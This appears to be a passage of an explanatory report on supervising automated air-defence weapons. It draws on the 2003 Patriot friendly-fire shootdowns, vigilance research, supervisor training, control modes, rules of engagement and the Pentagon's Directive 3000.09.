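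The software had classified the aircraft partly by its flight path. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, and a jet descending towards its base matched them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. It also found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

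The crew had little reason to expect that. The Army had trained them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". They had practised recognising generic threats but not concentrated on threats specific to Iraq or on identifying false alarms. The inquiry's criticism of the training is more serious because it found the crew fully trained, so more of the same training would not have helped.

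Several safeguards had also failed before the symbol appeared. The aircraft's IFF had a fault unknown to its crew, most likely a loss of power that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery could send encrypted IFF queries but lacked the codes for the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it reached headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider airspace picture. The inquiry called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked without its own links to headquarters, not that software chose the targets.

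The American investigation reached a similar judgment about the soldiers. It found that they had fired in perceived self-defence and followed existing procedures, and it found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### The second look that failed

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second look before Patriot fired again. Hawley writes that they put the launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode. The system could still identify and track targets but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

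On April 2, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to his carrier when a Patriot battery near Karbala mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi ballistic missile. The battery notified the headquarters coordinating air defence, which also classified it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery detected the aircraft and concluded that the battery was a target. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's summary that these reports made the operators "increasingly confident". Patriot missiles hit the aircraft and killed White.

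Agreement between the two batteries was weak evidence, because they used the same kind of radar and software. If each battery independently mistook an aircraft for a missile once in 1,000 cases, both would be wrong about the same aircraft only once in a million, but if the errors had a common cause, both could be wrong once in 1,000. Central Command's summary did not explain the mistake, but Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The same interference may have affected both batteries.

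The accounts differ about the last order. According to Central Command, the headquarters ordered the launch of two missiles. In Hawley's account, the officer in charge there only said, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant to prepare for a launch, but he either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were on automatic, and a launcher fired as soon as it was ready.

Both accounts could describe the same order, since readying a launcher in that mode amounted to ordering it to fire. If Hawley is right, the second look failed because the step meant to give a human time to think also fired the missile. The officer had to remember a setting made elsewhere while he believed a missile was on its way.

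An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer because he could have stopped the engagement after the launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it has happened. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the Central Command inquiry found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but the inquiry's public summary gave no details. A spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted.

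### Crew error, design and procedure

| | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Its broad criteria matched a descending jet | It reported a ballistic missile that did not exist |
| Crew | They fired within the rules when waiting would probably have corrected the error | An officer readied the launchers, perhaps without realising that they would fire |
| Procedure | The self-defence rules were too weak, and planners routed aircraft without considering the batteries' positions | Launchers went on standby while the software stayed on automatic |
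| Training | The Army taught crews to trust the system and gave them little practice with false alarms | The same training applied |
| Equipment | The aircraft's IFF failed, and the battery lacked codes and direct links | Interference probably affected the radar |

The Army had shaped the crews' decisions years earlier. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, drew on classified Army investigations and on interviews and observation at Fort Bliss, where the Army trained its air-defence crews. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users.) Operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but developers did not fully fix the problem, and the crews' training and procedures did not cover it. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. One Army board said that crews had practised "rote drills", and considered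 Patriot too lethal for people trained to such a limited standard.

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss, saw a "lack of vigilance" among operators and an "absolute trust in automation". Hawley accepts much of this description but blames the operators less, because they had done what the Army taught and rewarded. As designers automated more of the system, its crews gradually became supervisors, but nobody properly worked out what a supervisor needed to know or could be expected to do.

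The Defense Science Board (2005) described Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic" and suited to heavy missile attacks, but those attacks did not come. In 30 days, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot shot down two of those aircraft, or one for every 20,500 sorties. American units made only 11 engagements, so 18 per cent were against friendly aircraft. When almost everything in the sky is friendly, an error rate that is tiny per flight can be very high per shot.

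The board still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Eight of the nine engagements clearly succeeded, the ninth probably did, and no ballistic missile caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Any change that gives operators more time to doubt the software has to be weighed against those results. People also made a similar mistake when a US aircraft's crew mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy battery and fired on it.

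A later case of friendly fire at sea involved some of the same background problems. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier Harry S. Truman and narrowly missed another. Seck reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that the inquiry found a rapid series of missteps after a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. Those findings alone do not show that automatic fire played a part.

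### Hasty approval and late intervention

The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot to move towards a man-in-the-loop approach, with more operator control. Critics can reply that approving each action does not solve the problem, because a person who approves hundreds of correct proposals may stop judging them. The Tornado case supports this reply. The British summary says that the crew had about a minute to decide before launching the missile, so the process included a human decision, but the crew trusted the symbol.

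If an operator at the air base falls asleep or otherwise fails to respond, guns that need approval do not fire, while automatic guns may fire at a friendly aircraft that the software has misclassified. But if the operator is awake and believes every symbol on the screen, friendly aircraft are in equal danger under both kinds of control, because the operator will approve firing at any aircraft the software labels hostile.

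A supervisor can also intervene too late. He has to notice that the software is wrong, understand why, and stop it before the missile arrives. The F/A-18 case is an example if the batteries fired automatically, as Hawley says. The Army board thought there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight, but the officer had to recognise during that short flight that his own order had started a launch he did not intend.

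The experiments also apply more to late intervention than to the other failure. Mackworth's results apply most directly, because a supervisor of automatic guns watches a screen on which action is rarely needed. An operator who must approve each shot at least receives a request that draws attention to it. Endsley and Kiris's experiment also fits late intervention better, because it is about people who have to take over.

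Horowitz and Kahn's study is closer to hasty approval, since its respondents looked at an aircraft, received advice and gave an answer. So is Wolfe's search task, in which people judged one image after another and rarely found a target. If an approver's target is a software mistake, better software makes it rarer and easier to miss. In other vigilance experiments, people detected less when events came faster, which counts against asking one person for hundreds of approvals in an hour.

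None of these studies compares approval with veto using trained crews, the same weapon and the same errors, so they cannot show which kind of control results in fewer friendly aircraft being shot down. The evidence better supports the expectation that approval will work when requests are few and the operator has independent information, such as a flight plan or a camera picture. When the operator faces hundreds of requests and has only the software's own symbol to go on, approval may protect little more than a stop button would.

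### Breaks and planted test cases

Shorter watches have the clearest measured effect. Mackworth's half-hour break restored performance completely, and much shorter pauses can also help. In a 1958 experiment described in the 2025 review, Jenkins interrupted one group for 30 seconds every five minutes, which greatly reduced the fall in detections and the slowing of responses.

Both schedules would require extra staff in an air-defence crew. Half an hour on and half an hour off requires two people for each post. A 30-second pause takes less staff time, but a second person would still have to cover the screen, because a missile that arrives 13 seconds after detection could appear and strike during the pause. Each change of operator also brings in somebody who has not been following the situation and may need time to build up the awareness that Endsley and Kiris measured.

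Simply telling people to be careful does not seem to work. Mackworth told one group to expect more signals while a second display showed an aircraft in a "danger zone", but this had no effect on detection. A telephone message after an hour, encouraging people to try harder, sharply improved their performance. The interruption may have helped more than the encouragement, and people who had to wait for the call did worse overall.

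Feedback can reduce or remove the decline, but an operator in a war may never learn which contacts they judged correctly. Planted test cases would provide that feedback and make targets less rare. If the network added ten such critical contacts a day to its 101 referrals, about 10 per cent of what the operator saw would be critical. At the rates in Wolfe's experiment, the share of critical contacts missed would fall from 30 to 16 per cent, or about 14 fewer real ones missed in 100 days. Reviewing the extra cases would take only five minutes a day.

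There are two reasons to expect less in practice. First, Baddeley and Colquhoun found that people who see more targets raise more false alarms, and for someone supervising a weapon, a false alarm can mean holding fire against a real attacker. Second, when Wolfe and colleagues tested ways of correcting the rare-target effect in a later series of experiments, several failed. Short bursts of frequent targets with full feedback worked, and the benefit lasted when targets became rare again.

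The kind of test contacts that designers plant matters as much as how often they plant them. Patriot crews who practise on a stream of simulated missiles may become quicker to mistake a returning jet for a missile. Some test contacts should therefore look like missiles on the screen but turn out to be friendly aircraft, so that crews become readier to question the software. In a live system, the designers must also make sure that the weapons cannot fire at a planted contact and that the crew cannot dismiss a real one as a test.

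### Displays that show doubt

A display can show how confident the software is as well as its answer. In a 2006 study, John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter had instructor pilots fly a simulator through icing with an automated decision aid. Some pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while others saw its confidence change from moment to moment. The second group had fewer stalls and was more likely to reverse a response that was not working.

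An overall accuracy figure may have much less effect. In Lamparth and colleagues' crisis game, the AI's accuracy in tests made no significant difference to the teams' recommendations. The players were advising on policy, not operating a weapon, so the two studies do not conflict. But an operator cannot use an average to tell whether a given contact is one of the errors.

Even a changing confidence figure fails when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong classification. The Tornado met all of Patriot's criteria, so a display might have shown high confidence and made the crew more certain. A display could have helped more by showing the reasons for the classification, such as a descending path, no IFF reply and no match with any missile Iraq was known to own. The crew could then have asked whether a friendly jet with a broken transponder would look the same.

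Other features of a display affect whether people notice a warning. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect more signals when they can both see and hear them, and that strengthening signals halfway through a watch can reverse the decline in detection. Designers can use these findings for cases that the software refers to a person, but the software cannot sound an alarm for an error it has not recognised.

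When a human can step in may matter more than the design of the screen. Hawley's main complaint about Patriot's automatic mode was that it gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement. Ballistic missiles left too little time for a human to manage each step. A design could let the software fire at those by itself but require approval to fire at a suspected anti-radiation missile when the operator has a minute to decide. That design would not have protected the F/A-18, because Patriot had classified it as a ballistic missile.

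## Training people to supervise

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained to recognise threats and fire quickly, which is a different job from supervising software. Anania, Wheeler Atkinson and colleagues (2020) examined what US Navy crews would have to learn to work with uncrewed and autonomous aircraft in *Considerations for Adapting Training Technologies for Manned-Unmanned Teaming Operations*. Together, their paper and later ones cover five skills, which the automatic guns at the air base can illustrate.

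| Skill | Operator who approves each shot | Supervisor of automatic fire |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits | Applies the commander's rules to one target at a time | Chooses the sector, heights and target types in advance, and has to foresee what else might enter them |
| Knowing how the system fails | Has to recognise a bad proposal | Has to know in which conditions the software decides badly, because nobody looks at most of its decisions |
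| Noticing a change | Gets a request that draws attention to each target | Has to notice unprompted that the weather, the air traffic or the enemy's behaviour has changed |
| Taking over | Already has control | Has to understand the situation and act within seconds |
| Handing back | Never has to | Has to judge when the software is reliable again |

A system's average accuracy is a poor guide to how it fails. Suppose the battery's software classifies 99 per cent of contacts correctly in clear weather but only 60 per cent in fog, and one contact in ten comes in fog. Its overall accuracy is then about 95 per cent, and a supervisor who knows only that figure will trust it in fog. Anania and colleagues cite research that an aid that is less than about 70 per cent reliable can make people perform worse than they would without it. They recommend refresher training on a system's reliability and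 limitations.

In 2012 the Defense Science Board asked for training that explicitly builds trust in autonomous systems. Anania and colleagues want trust to match the system's reliability, which seems a better aim after the Patriot friendly-fire shootdowns.

A supervisor usually has to put several small signs together to notice a change, and training can teach people which signs matter. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring as collecting evidence until there is enough to justify stepping in. One missed drone may be bad luck, but if the battery misses three in a row from the same direction, just after the enemy has started using a new decoy, the supervisor should probably take over.

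Even a trained supervisor needs the authority to intervene and enough time to do so before harm occurs, according to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026).

### One case in a million contacts

Critical cases are too rare for supervisors to learn these skills on the job. In the invented network that detects 10,000 contacts a day, one contact a day was critical. Suppose critical contacts come in 100 equally common types, such as an airliner off its route, a friendly jet with a dead transponder or a medical helicopter flying unusually low. Each type then occurs once in a million contacts, or once every 100 days.

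With three shifts a day, each type turns up once in 300 shifts. A supervisor who works 200 shifts a year therefore meets each type about once every 18 months on average. Through chance alone, this supervisor will have met only about 49 of the 100 types after a year and about 86 after a three-year posting. Meeting one particular type ten times would take 15 years on average.

Even these figures overstate how much a supervisor learns from experience, because they are calculated as if the supervisor sees every critical contact and later learns what it was. If the software passes a friendly jet as routine and the guns happen to miss it, nobody at the site learns anything from the incident.

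Quiet shifts may make supervisors complacent, because each one seems to confirm that checking was unnecessary. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports that people who operate systems that fail once in 10 million hours of use tend to underestimate the chance of an error and trust the system too much. In five years at the site, a supervisor will work a thousand shifts but meet each type of critical case only about three times.

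### How often a simulator should raise the alarm

With a simulator, trainees can practice on critical contacts without waiting for them to occur. If each case takes 15 minutes, including a short discussion, a trainee can work through 32 in an eight-hour day. Seeing that many at the site would take about 96 shifts, and an instructor could not choose which types appeared.

The higher rate also changes what the signs on the screen mean. Suppose that 90 per cent of the attackers and 10 per cent of the friendly aircraft referred by the software descend steeply towards the base.

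| | Simulator: half of referrals are attackers | Site: one referral in 100 is an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers descending steeply, per 100 referrals | 45 | 0.9 |
| Friendly aircraft descending steeply, per 100 referrals | 5 | 9.9 |
| Chance that a steep descent is an attack | 90% | 8% |

A trainee who learns in the simulator to fire at anything that descends steeply will be right nine times out of ten there. If the trainee follows that rule at the site, 11 of every 12 targets they fire at will be friendly.

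Copying the site's rate exactly has the opposite drawback. About seven in ten eight-hour sessions would contain no critical contact, so the trainee would practise little except waiting. One solution is to hold two kinds of session. In busy sessions, trainees learn to tell the types apart, and friendly lookalikes should greatly outnumber attackers. Quiet sessions last for hours and contain zero, one or two critical contacts, and the trainees do not know how many.

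No single rate of hostile contacts is correct for war, either. On the night of a raid, most contacts may be hostile, and a supervisor who has learned to expect one attacker in 100 may hold fire too long. Trainees therefore also need practice in changing their expectations when they receive an intelligence warning of an attack, and in changing them back afterwards.

### A course that begins by hand

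In *Situation Awareness Training as a Prerequisite for Handling Complexity in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2024), Stensrud, Simonsen and colleagues proposed a course for soldiers who direct Valkyrie, an experimental swarm of reconnaissance drones in Norway. The operator gives an order such as "search along axis", and each drone works out its own movements.

The course has three phases. Trainees first learn what the drones can do alone in surroundings that vary in complexity (some have civilians near a target, for example) and in how fast they change. Next they learn how changing conditions reduce or expand what the drones can do alone. Drones that handle three tasks alone in a quiet area may manage only one in a crowded area where everything is moving. Finally, trainees plan and carry out simulated missions, decide how closely to work with the drones, and get feedback on that decision. Some missions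 become simple again, so trainees also practise handing tasks back to the drones.

The Norwegian team expects people to learn a lot from making wrong choices. That is plausible, but the paper is a proposal for experiments and has no results. The phases also focus on changes in the surroundings, while a gun crew has to cope with software that makes mistakes in ordinary conditions. A course for that crew could have four steps, some better supported than others.

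1. **Manual practice.** Trainees classify contacts and decide on each shot themselves, at a pace that a person can manage. Lisanne Bainbridge warned in 1983 that when automation fails, people need the very skills it has taken over from them, and that they need them when the problem is already too hard for the machine. Endsley and Kiris's experiment also favours people who keep some control. Neither shows that manual practice at the start of a career produces better supervisors years later.
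2. **Planted faults.** The software now runs the battery, and the instructor secretly makes it fail, for example by labelling a returning jet as a missile. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than people who did the task by hand. This supports planting faults only indirectly. That trainees will stay alert months later, on a system that hardly ever fails, is an inference.
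3. **Sudden loss.** In the middle of a raid, the instructor switches the software off. The crew have to work out which contacts it was already engaging and carry on by hand. Endsley and Kiris showed that taking over is hard, but not that drills make it easier.
4. **Review.** The crew replay the session and go through the interventions they made and those they missed. Feedback has better support than the other steps, because it reduced or removed the decline in attention in laboratory watches.

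Complacency affects experts as well as novices, so experienced crews need to repeat the second and third steps. The review also needs an instructor who understands why the software acted as it did. Anania and colleagues point out that an instructor without this understanding cannot give useful feedback. A simulator for this course should therefore record the reasons for the software's actions along with its shots.

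The review must also count unnecessary interventions. Suppose the software chooses 100 targets and gets ten wrong. One trainee stops nine of the wrong shots and 30 of the right ones, while another stops seven wrong shots and three right ones. If the review counted only the wrong shots each trainee missed, the first trainee would score higher despite letting 30 attackers through by stopping correct shots.

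Instructors also need many planted faults to judge a supervisor. Someone who misses one fault in seven on average still has about a 5 per cent chance of catching 20 in a row, so a perfect score over 20 faults is encouraging but doesn't prove much.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests prompting people at high-stakes moments with questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?" Nobody would have time to answer during a raid, but in the review an instructor could pause the recording just before a shot and ask such a question.

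The Army Research Laboratory has tested how soldiers adapt to this kind of work over a longer period. Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026) reports that 13 soldiers spent two weeks in a simulation with a crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, an aircraft and drones launched during the mission. They faced a human-controlled opposing force. The soldiers quickly learned to coordinate, and their reported workload stayed stable as missions became more complex.

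The result is encouraging, but a stable workload doesn't show that the soldiers supervised well, because someone who has stopped checking the robots will also report a manageable workload. To tell the difference, researchers would have to plant faults and count how many the soldiers caught.

### When nobody does the job by hand

Many of today's supervisors did the job manually before software took it over. If the air base stops manual practice and each crew member serves there for three years, then after three years nobody on the crew will have decided whether to fire without the software. Instructors with manual experience may stay in the service for another decade, but their successors will have learned from a simulator.

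*Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* raises the possibility that people's skills decline without their noticing. A commander who checks only results will also miss the decline, because the crew's results look good as long as the software works. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* goes further and argues that the act of overseeing a system wears down the abilities needed to oversee it.

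CNA's *Addressing AI's Operational Challenges*, published in October 2021, found that the US Navy and Marine Corps were paying too little attention to the people who would work with autonomous machines. CNA examined six strategy documents. One of them, a memorandum on combining crewed and uncrewed forces, directed one staff office to provide "a novel force" but gave no similar direction to the office responsible for personnel.

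CNA expected that these jobs might require near-constant training as the technology changed, which would make lost skills much more expensive. It also observed that the personnel system generally treats people of the same rank and occupation as interchangeable. We can infer that such a system could easily post the last sergeant who has run the guns by hand to a desk job, because no record marks that experience as valuable. Autonomy may not free people for extra practice either. CNA notes that when the Air Force introduced uncrewed aircraft, the amount of human work did not fall, because the aircraft created more work in maintenance and intelligence.

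Training should preserve the skills that a supervisor's judgment depends on, such as telling a jet from a missile by its path or knowing how long the ammunition will last. *The digital scalpel*, a commentary on AI in surgery, similarly argues that training must preserve basic operating skills because the AI will not always be available, but it reports no trial of how much practice that takes. Some manual skills aren't worth preserving. No person can aim a gun at a missile that arrives 13 seconds after detection, and autopilots have made long flights safer by sparing pilots hours of continuous attention.

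Practice need not take much staff time. If each of 15 crew members spent ten of their 200 shifts a year deciding shots by hand in a simulator, the site would lose 150 shifts, or three quarters of one person's working year.

For now, flying drones is giving the US Army a supply of people with manual experience. At Fort Stewart in Georgia, soldiers in an armoured brigade start on Liftoff, a commercial drone-flying game, and then fly real drones by hand. Military Times' *Ukraine is reshaping the armored battlefield* (2026) describes one of them, who volunteered and never attended a formal drone school. According to MeriTalk's *Army Moves to Equip Every Squad With Small Drones*, the Army had fielded 10,000 small attack drones by September 2026 and was fielding another 30,000, but the official in charge said that it still had to qualify pilots at squad level. He considered training under jamming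 particularly important.

These pilots could supervise swarms well because they know how a drone behaves in wind or when the video starts to break up. The Army will have to get that knowledge elsewhere if the next generation of drones needs no pilots.

### Choosing a mode and living with it

Anania and colleagues report that in 2012 the Defense Science Board recommended including autonomous systems in war games and in training before deployment. Four years later, the board asked for opposing forces with autonomous systems.

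The Army now teaches something close to this at Fort Benning in Georgia. *Fort Benning trains Army leaders to integrate robotic and autonomous systems* (Murnin, 2026) describes a three-week course for officers from first lieutenant to major and for senior sergeants. The first of three planned trial runs began in February 2026. Students learn what ground robots and small drones can and cannot do, and how terrain, weather and the radio spectrum affect them. In one exercise, an instructor plays "a thinking, adaptive enemy" and forces students to change their plans. In a later one, they act as the commander of an armoured company with robots attached and plan a defence.

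These exercises are almost small war games. The course is for leaders who plan with robots. Murnin mentions no drill in which students take over from failing software, so the course probably helps more with the first two of the five skills than with the other three.

An exercise like this could easily include control modes. Suppose an officer commands the air base for six turns of one day each:

- On day 2, the officer expects a raid and puts the battery on automatic. It stops the raid but also shoots down a returning tanker aircraft.
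- For the next two days, friendly aircraft avoid the base, and half the patrols don't fly.
- The officer goes back to approving each shot. On day 4, eight drones get through and burn the fuel depot.
- On day 5, the officer allows automatic fire again, but only outside the corridor that returning aircraft use.

The officer learns that the consequences last after the control mode changes, and that a narrower limit may be better than either extreme. The officer can also draw a false lesson from the umpire's dice, because a sensible choice sometimes ends badly. The instructor should therefore give the odds afterwards and replay the decisive turn in the other mode.

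A war game in which the player draws a card that reads "the battery has misidentified an aircraft" cannot teach a supervisor to spot that error on a crowded screen, take over in ten seconds or work the controls under stress. Soldiers need a simulator to learn those skills. They also need field trials, where dust covers a camera or a hill blocks the radio, because a simulator contains only the faults its designers thought of.

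### Robot trucks at Fort Bragg

From August 17 to 28, 2026, soldiers and developers at Fort Bragg in North Carolina tested robots for clearing a path through mines and obstacles, one of the most dangerous jobs in an army. The trials were part of Project Sandhills, which began in late 2022. Allums (2026) reports in *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today’s Battlefield* that soldiers built digital routes and sent autonomous trucks along them to breach the obstacles. One of the vehicles fired a line charge, a long explosive hose that clears a lane when it detonates.

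Another truck carried a turret that tracked drones by sound and sight and shot them down within seconds. Axios' *At Fort Bragg, a jam session for a "new era of warfare"* (2026) gives an eyewitness account of its 12-gauge shotgun shredding two targets in flight. The turret needed a human's authorisation to fire.

The soldiers used two kinds of control on the same range. They set a truck's route beforehand and let it drive, but decided for themselves whether to shoot. This gave them practice in setting limits, the first of the supervisor's skills. The Army's account describes successful breaches and quick shots, but gives no figures for how often a truck went wrong, how soon a soldier noticed or how long it took to regain control. It also doesn't show how much of the turret's few seconds was spent on human authorisation.

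The developers collected soldiers' feedback, and having them there was useful for improving the machines. It may have been less useful for training supervisors. If a truck stops and the engineer who wrote its software walks over to fix it, the soldiers learn little about handling the fault alone.

Captain Denny Drummey, the project's operations officer, called the equipment a "fight-tonight" capability. The published results support that claim for the machines' performance on a range, but provide little evidence about whether crews could supervise them in battle.

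The trials also show how combat engineers could lose manual skills. Colonel Jeff Burges, who commands the brigade in charge of the project, told reporters that the days of "a soldier running with a grapnel hook" were gone. (Engineers throw the hook and drag it back to set off tripwires.) Replacing that soldier with a truck could save lives, but if the truck breaks down halfway across a minefield, someone has to finish clearing the lane. Even if the truck gets across, a supervisor has to judge whether the lane is safe for the vehicles behind it, and engineers who have cleared lanes themselves will probably judge that better.

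Other Army units are preparing to give each person more machines. In an experiment in California, an artillery crew in one vehicle directed a robotic rocket launcher and a robotic resupply truck. An officer quoted in DVIDS's *75th Field Artillery Brigade Leads Continuous Transformation at Project Convergence* said that a section chief could "theoretically" supervise several launchers from the vehicle, though the crew in the experiment had only one.

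Dave Rowland, a retired colonel, and Brian Hester, a retired command sergeant major, want brigades to train with large numbers of autonomous systems at their home bases, so that they find the failures before they go to a combat training centre. According to Military Times, they argue that soldiers should progress from operating one system to supervising several and eventually to commanding autonomous formations. The early stages would give soldiers the manual experience they need for the later ones.

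The Sandhills equipment is due for further assessments before it joins an exercise at the National Training Center in autumn 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Interview with Col. Burges and Col. Monaghan*. An observer there could record when a truck leaves its route, when its supervisor notices and when the supervisor regains control. If the soldiers couldn't contact the developers and the opposing force jammed the link without warning, those times would show how well soldiers supervise the trucks under pressure.

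## Doctrine, authority and responsibility

Even a well-trained supervisor can enforce only the limits set in doctrine, the official guidance on how a force should fight, and in the orders for each operation. When a human approves every shot, orders can be vague because the operator resolves unclear cases before firing. An automatic battery fires without that approval, so its commander has to make those judgments in advance and express them in terms that software can measure.

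### Who may change the control mode

Suppose a regional air commander decides whether any battery at an air base may fire automatically. The base commander sets the hours, sectors and target types for automatic fire, and a battery officer supervises the guns during each shift. Doctrine must specify which of them may change the firing mode during a raid.

One workable rule would let the battery officer switch back to approval at any time, but allow only the base commander to permit automatic fire or widen its limits. Whoever first sees the software malfunction can then restrain it at once, while the more dangerous decision to loosen control stays with someone who knows what else is flying. Switching back to approval may let drones through if a neighbouring battery has left a sector open because it expects automatic fire there, so the battery officer has to report every change immediately.

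Commanders also need to state in their orders which control mode they are assuming. By one account, the order to ready the Patriot launchers near Karbala led to a missile launch only because the batteries were in automatic mode.

Two links can fail during a raid. If the battery loses contact with headquarters, it still has its orders, but its list of friendly flights becomes outdated. If the officer's console loses contact with the guns, nobody can veto a shot. The commander could set rules that restrict the guns' fire in steps once contact is lost. For ten minutes they might fire as before, then only at objects as fast as a missile, and after an hour not at all. Having these rules in place before the jamming starts matters more than the exact steps, because nobody can send them afterwards.

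### One order in two versions

Rules of engagement define when and against whom a military may use force. For a human crew, the base commander might write: "Between 22:00 and 04:00, engage aircraft that show hostile intent towards the base. Identify them positively where time allows. Avoid danger to friendly aircraft and civilians."

An experienced crew could follow this order, but a radar cannot measure hostile intent. Somebody has to convert each phrase into a limit (the numbers are invented):

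| Order for a crew | Limit for the software |
|---|---|
| Between 22:00 and 04:00 | At 04:00 by the battery's clock, the guns go back to needing approval |
| Aircraft that show hostile intent towards the base | Objects within 4 km, flying at 30 to 80 metres a second, on a course that passes within 300 metres of a building on the base |
| Identify them positively where time allows | Radar and camera must agree until the object is 2 km away; after that, the radar is enough |
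| Avoid danger to friendly aircraft | No automatic fire at anything that answers the friend-or-foe query, or inside the landing corridor |
| Avoid danger to civilians | No automatic fire at low angles towards the village |

Suppose a friendly surveillance drone with a dead transponder returns outside the corridor at 50 metres a second. The camera cannot identify it in fog. At 2 km, radar alone is enough for the guns to fire, and they shoot it down. A soldier who had watched it take off an hour earlier might have held fire.

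Suppose an enemy drone hovers 3 km away and directs artillery onto the runway. A crew would probably see hostile intent, but the software ignores the drone because it is below the minimum speed. The commander could remove that minimum, but the guns might then fire at balloons and the base's own hovering drones. Each such correction trades one error for another, and somebody has to decide which is worse.

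The landing corridor also creates an opening, because an operator has to approve every shot there. If the corridor is 2 km wide, it takes up about 8 per cent of the circumference of a circle drawn 4 km from the base, but an attacker who discovers it can send all twenty drones through it.

The commander could limit the ban on automatic fire in the corridor to the times when an aircraft is due. If eight aircraft land during a six-hour night and each needs the corridor for five minutes, the ban applies for 40 minutes in total. But an aircraft that arrives ten minutes late would then fly into a corridor where the guns may fire automatically. The order must therefore set the limits and name the person who tells the battery about delays.

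Some judgments cannot be converted into fixed limits. The law of war forbids attacks in which the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. If a drone is about to hit a barracks with 50 people inside, a human might fire at it despite a small risk of shells landing near the village, but the limit in the table forbids the shot in every case. The commander can allow exceptions by having the software refer such cases to an operator, provided the operator has time to answer.

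### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, although many people believe that US policy does. Tan explains that operators need not control the weapon constantly, but those who authorise and use it must follow the law of war, safety rules and military doctrine. The base commander who wrote the limits in the table exercised this kind of judgment hours before the guns fired.

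The directive also requires realistic testing of hardware and software. Most weapons that select their own targets need approval from senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before fielding. Supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks can be exempt from this review, so the air-base battery might never need it.

"Appropriate" has no fixed meaning. The United States told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment changes with the surroundings. Tan lists the weapon's function, the time available and the ways it might fail among the factors. The vagueness lets one policy cover both a warship's last line of defense gun and a drone that hunts tanks. It also makes a violation hard to prove, since officers who disagree about what was appropriate have no threshold to point to.

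Official statements help reinforce the mistaken belief. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, NDTV's syndicated copy of the report. That promise goes further than the directive. It is also hard to reconcile with the automatic modes of Phalanx and Patriot, unless the official did not count their software as AI. Tan found no reports that the United States has deployed fully autonomous offensive weapons, but also no official statement that it has not.

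### A deadline that passed in September

The presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version by early December. On September 16, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) still described the 2023 text as the rule in force. The Pentagon could have finished an update without publishing it, so the current status is uncertain.

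The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives some idea of the likely direction of policy. It requires all AI the security agencies adopt to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. The definition does not mention approval before an action, so a battery on automatic fire would meet it if a supervisor could shut the battery down. EPIC, a privacy group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the document gives only "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties.

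The Pentagon had already changed its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. Bloomberg reviewed the document, which is unclassified but not public. It describes an expected shift from current systems, in which a human initiates actions, to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the document, the speed of war and progress by adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them, and it cautions against relying too much on AI output without human oversight.

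A Joint Staff spokesperson told Bloomberg that the revision drew on lessons from exercises and war games, among other sources. War games may therefore already be shaping the move to on-the-loop control. Outsiders can see neither the games nor the doctrine, so they can't check whether players chose the control mode and suffered from the machines' mistakes, or whether automatic fire simply made their weapons better.

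### Who answers for the shot

The April doctrine makes commanders responsible for the "priorities, effects, and timing" of strikes in their area, whatever automated tools they use. They are also responsible for following the law of war and the rules of engagement. This prevents a commander from blaming the software, but it doesn't settle what, if anything, the commander did wrong when automatic guns shoot down a friendly aircraft.

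At the air base, the answer could depend on how the mistake happened:

- If the guns stayed within their limits, the base commander answers for having set limits that allowed the shot.
- If the guns fired outside their limits, the developers and the officials who approved the weapon have to explain why testing did not reveal the fault.
- If the tower never reported a late aircraft, the fault lies in the tower or in the order that left nobody with that job.
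- If the battery officer had the time and the information to stop the guns but did nothing, the officer answers for that.

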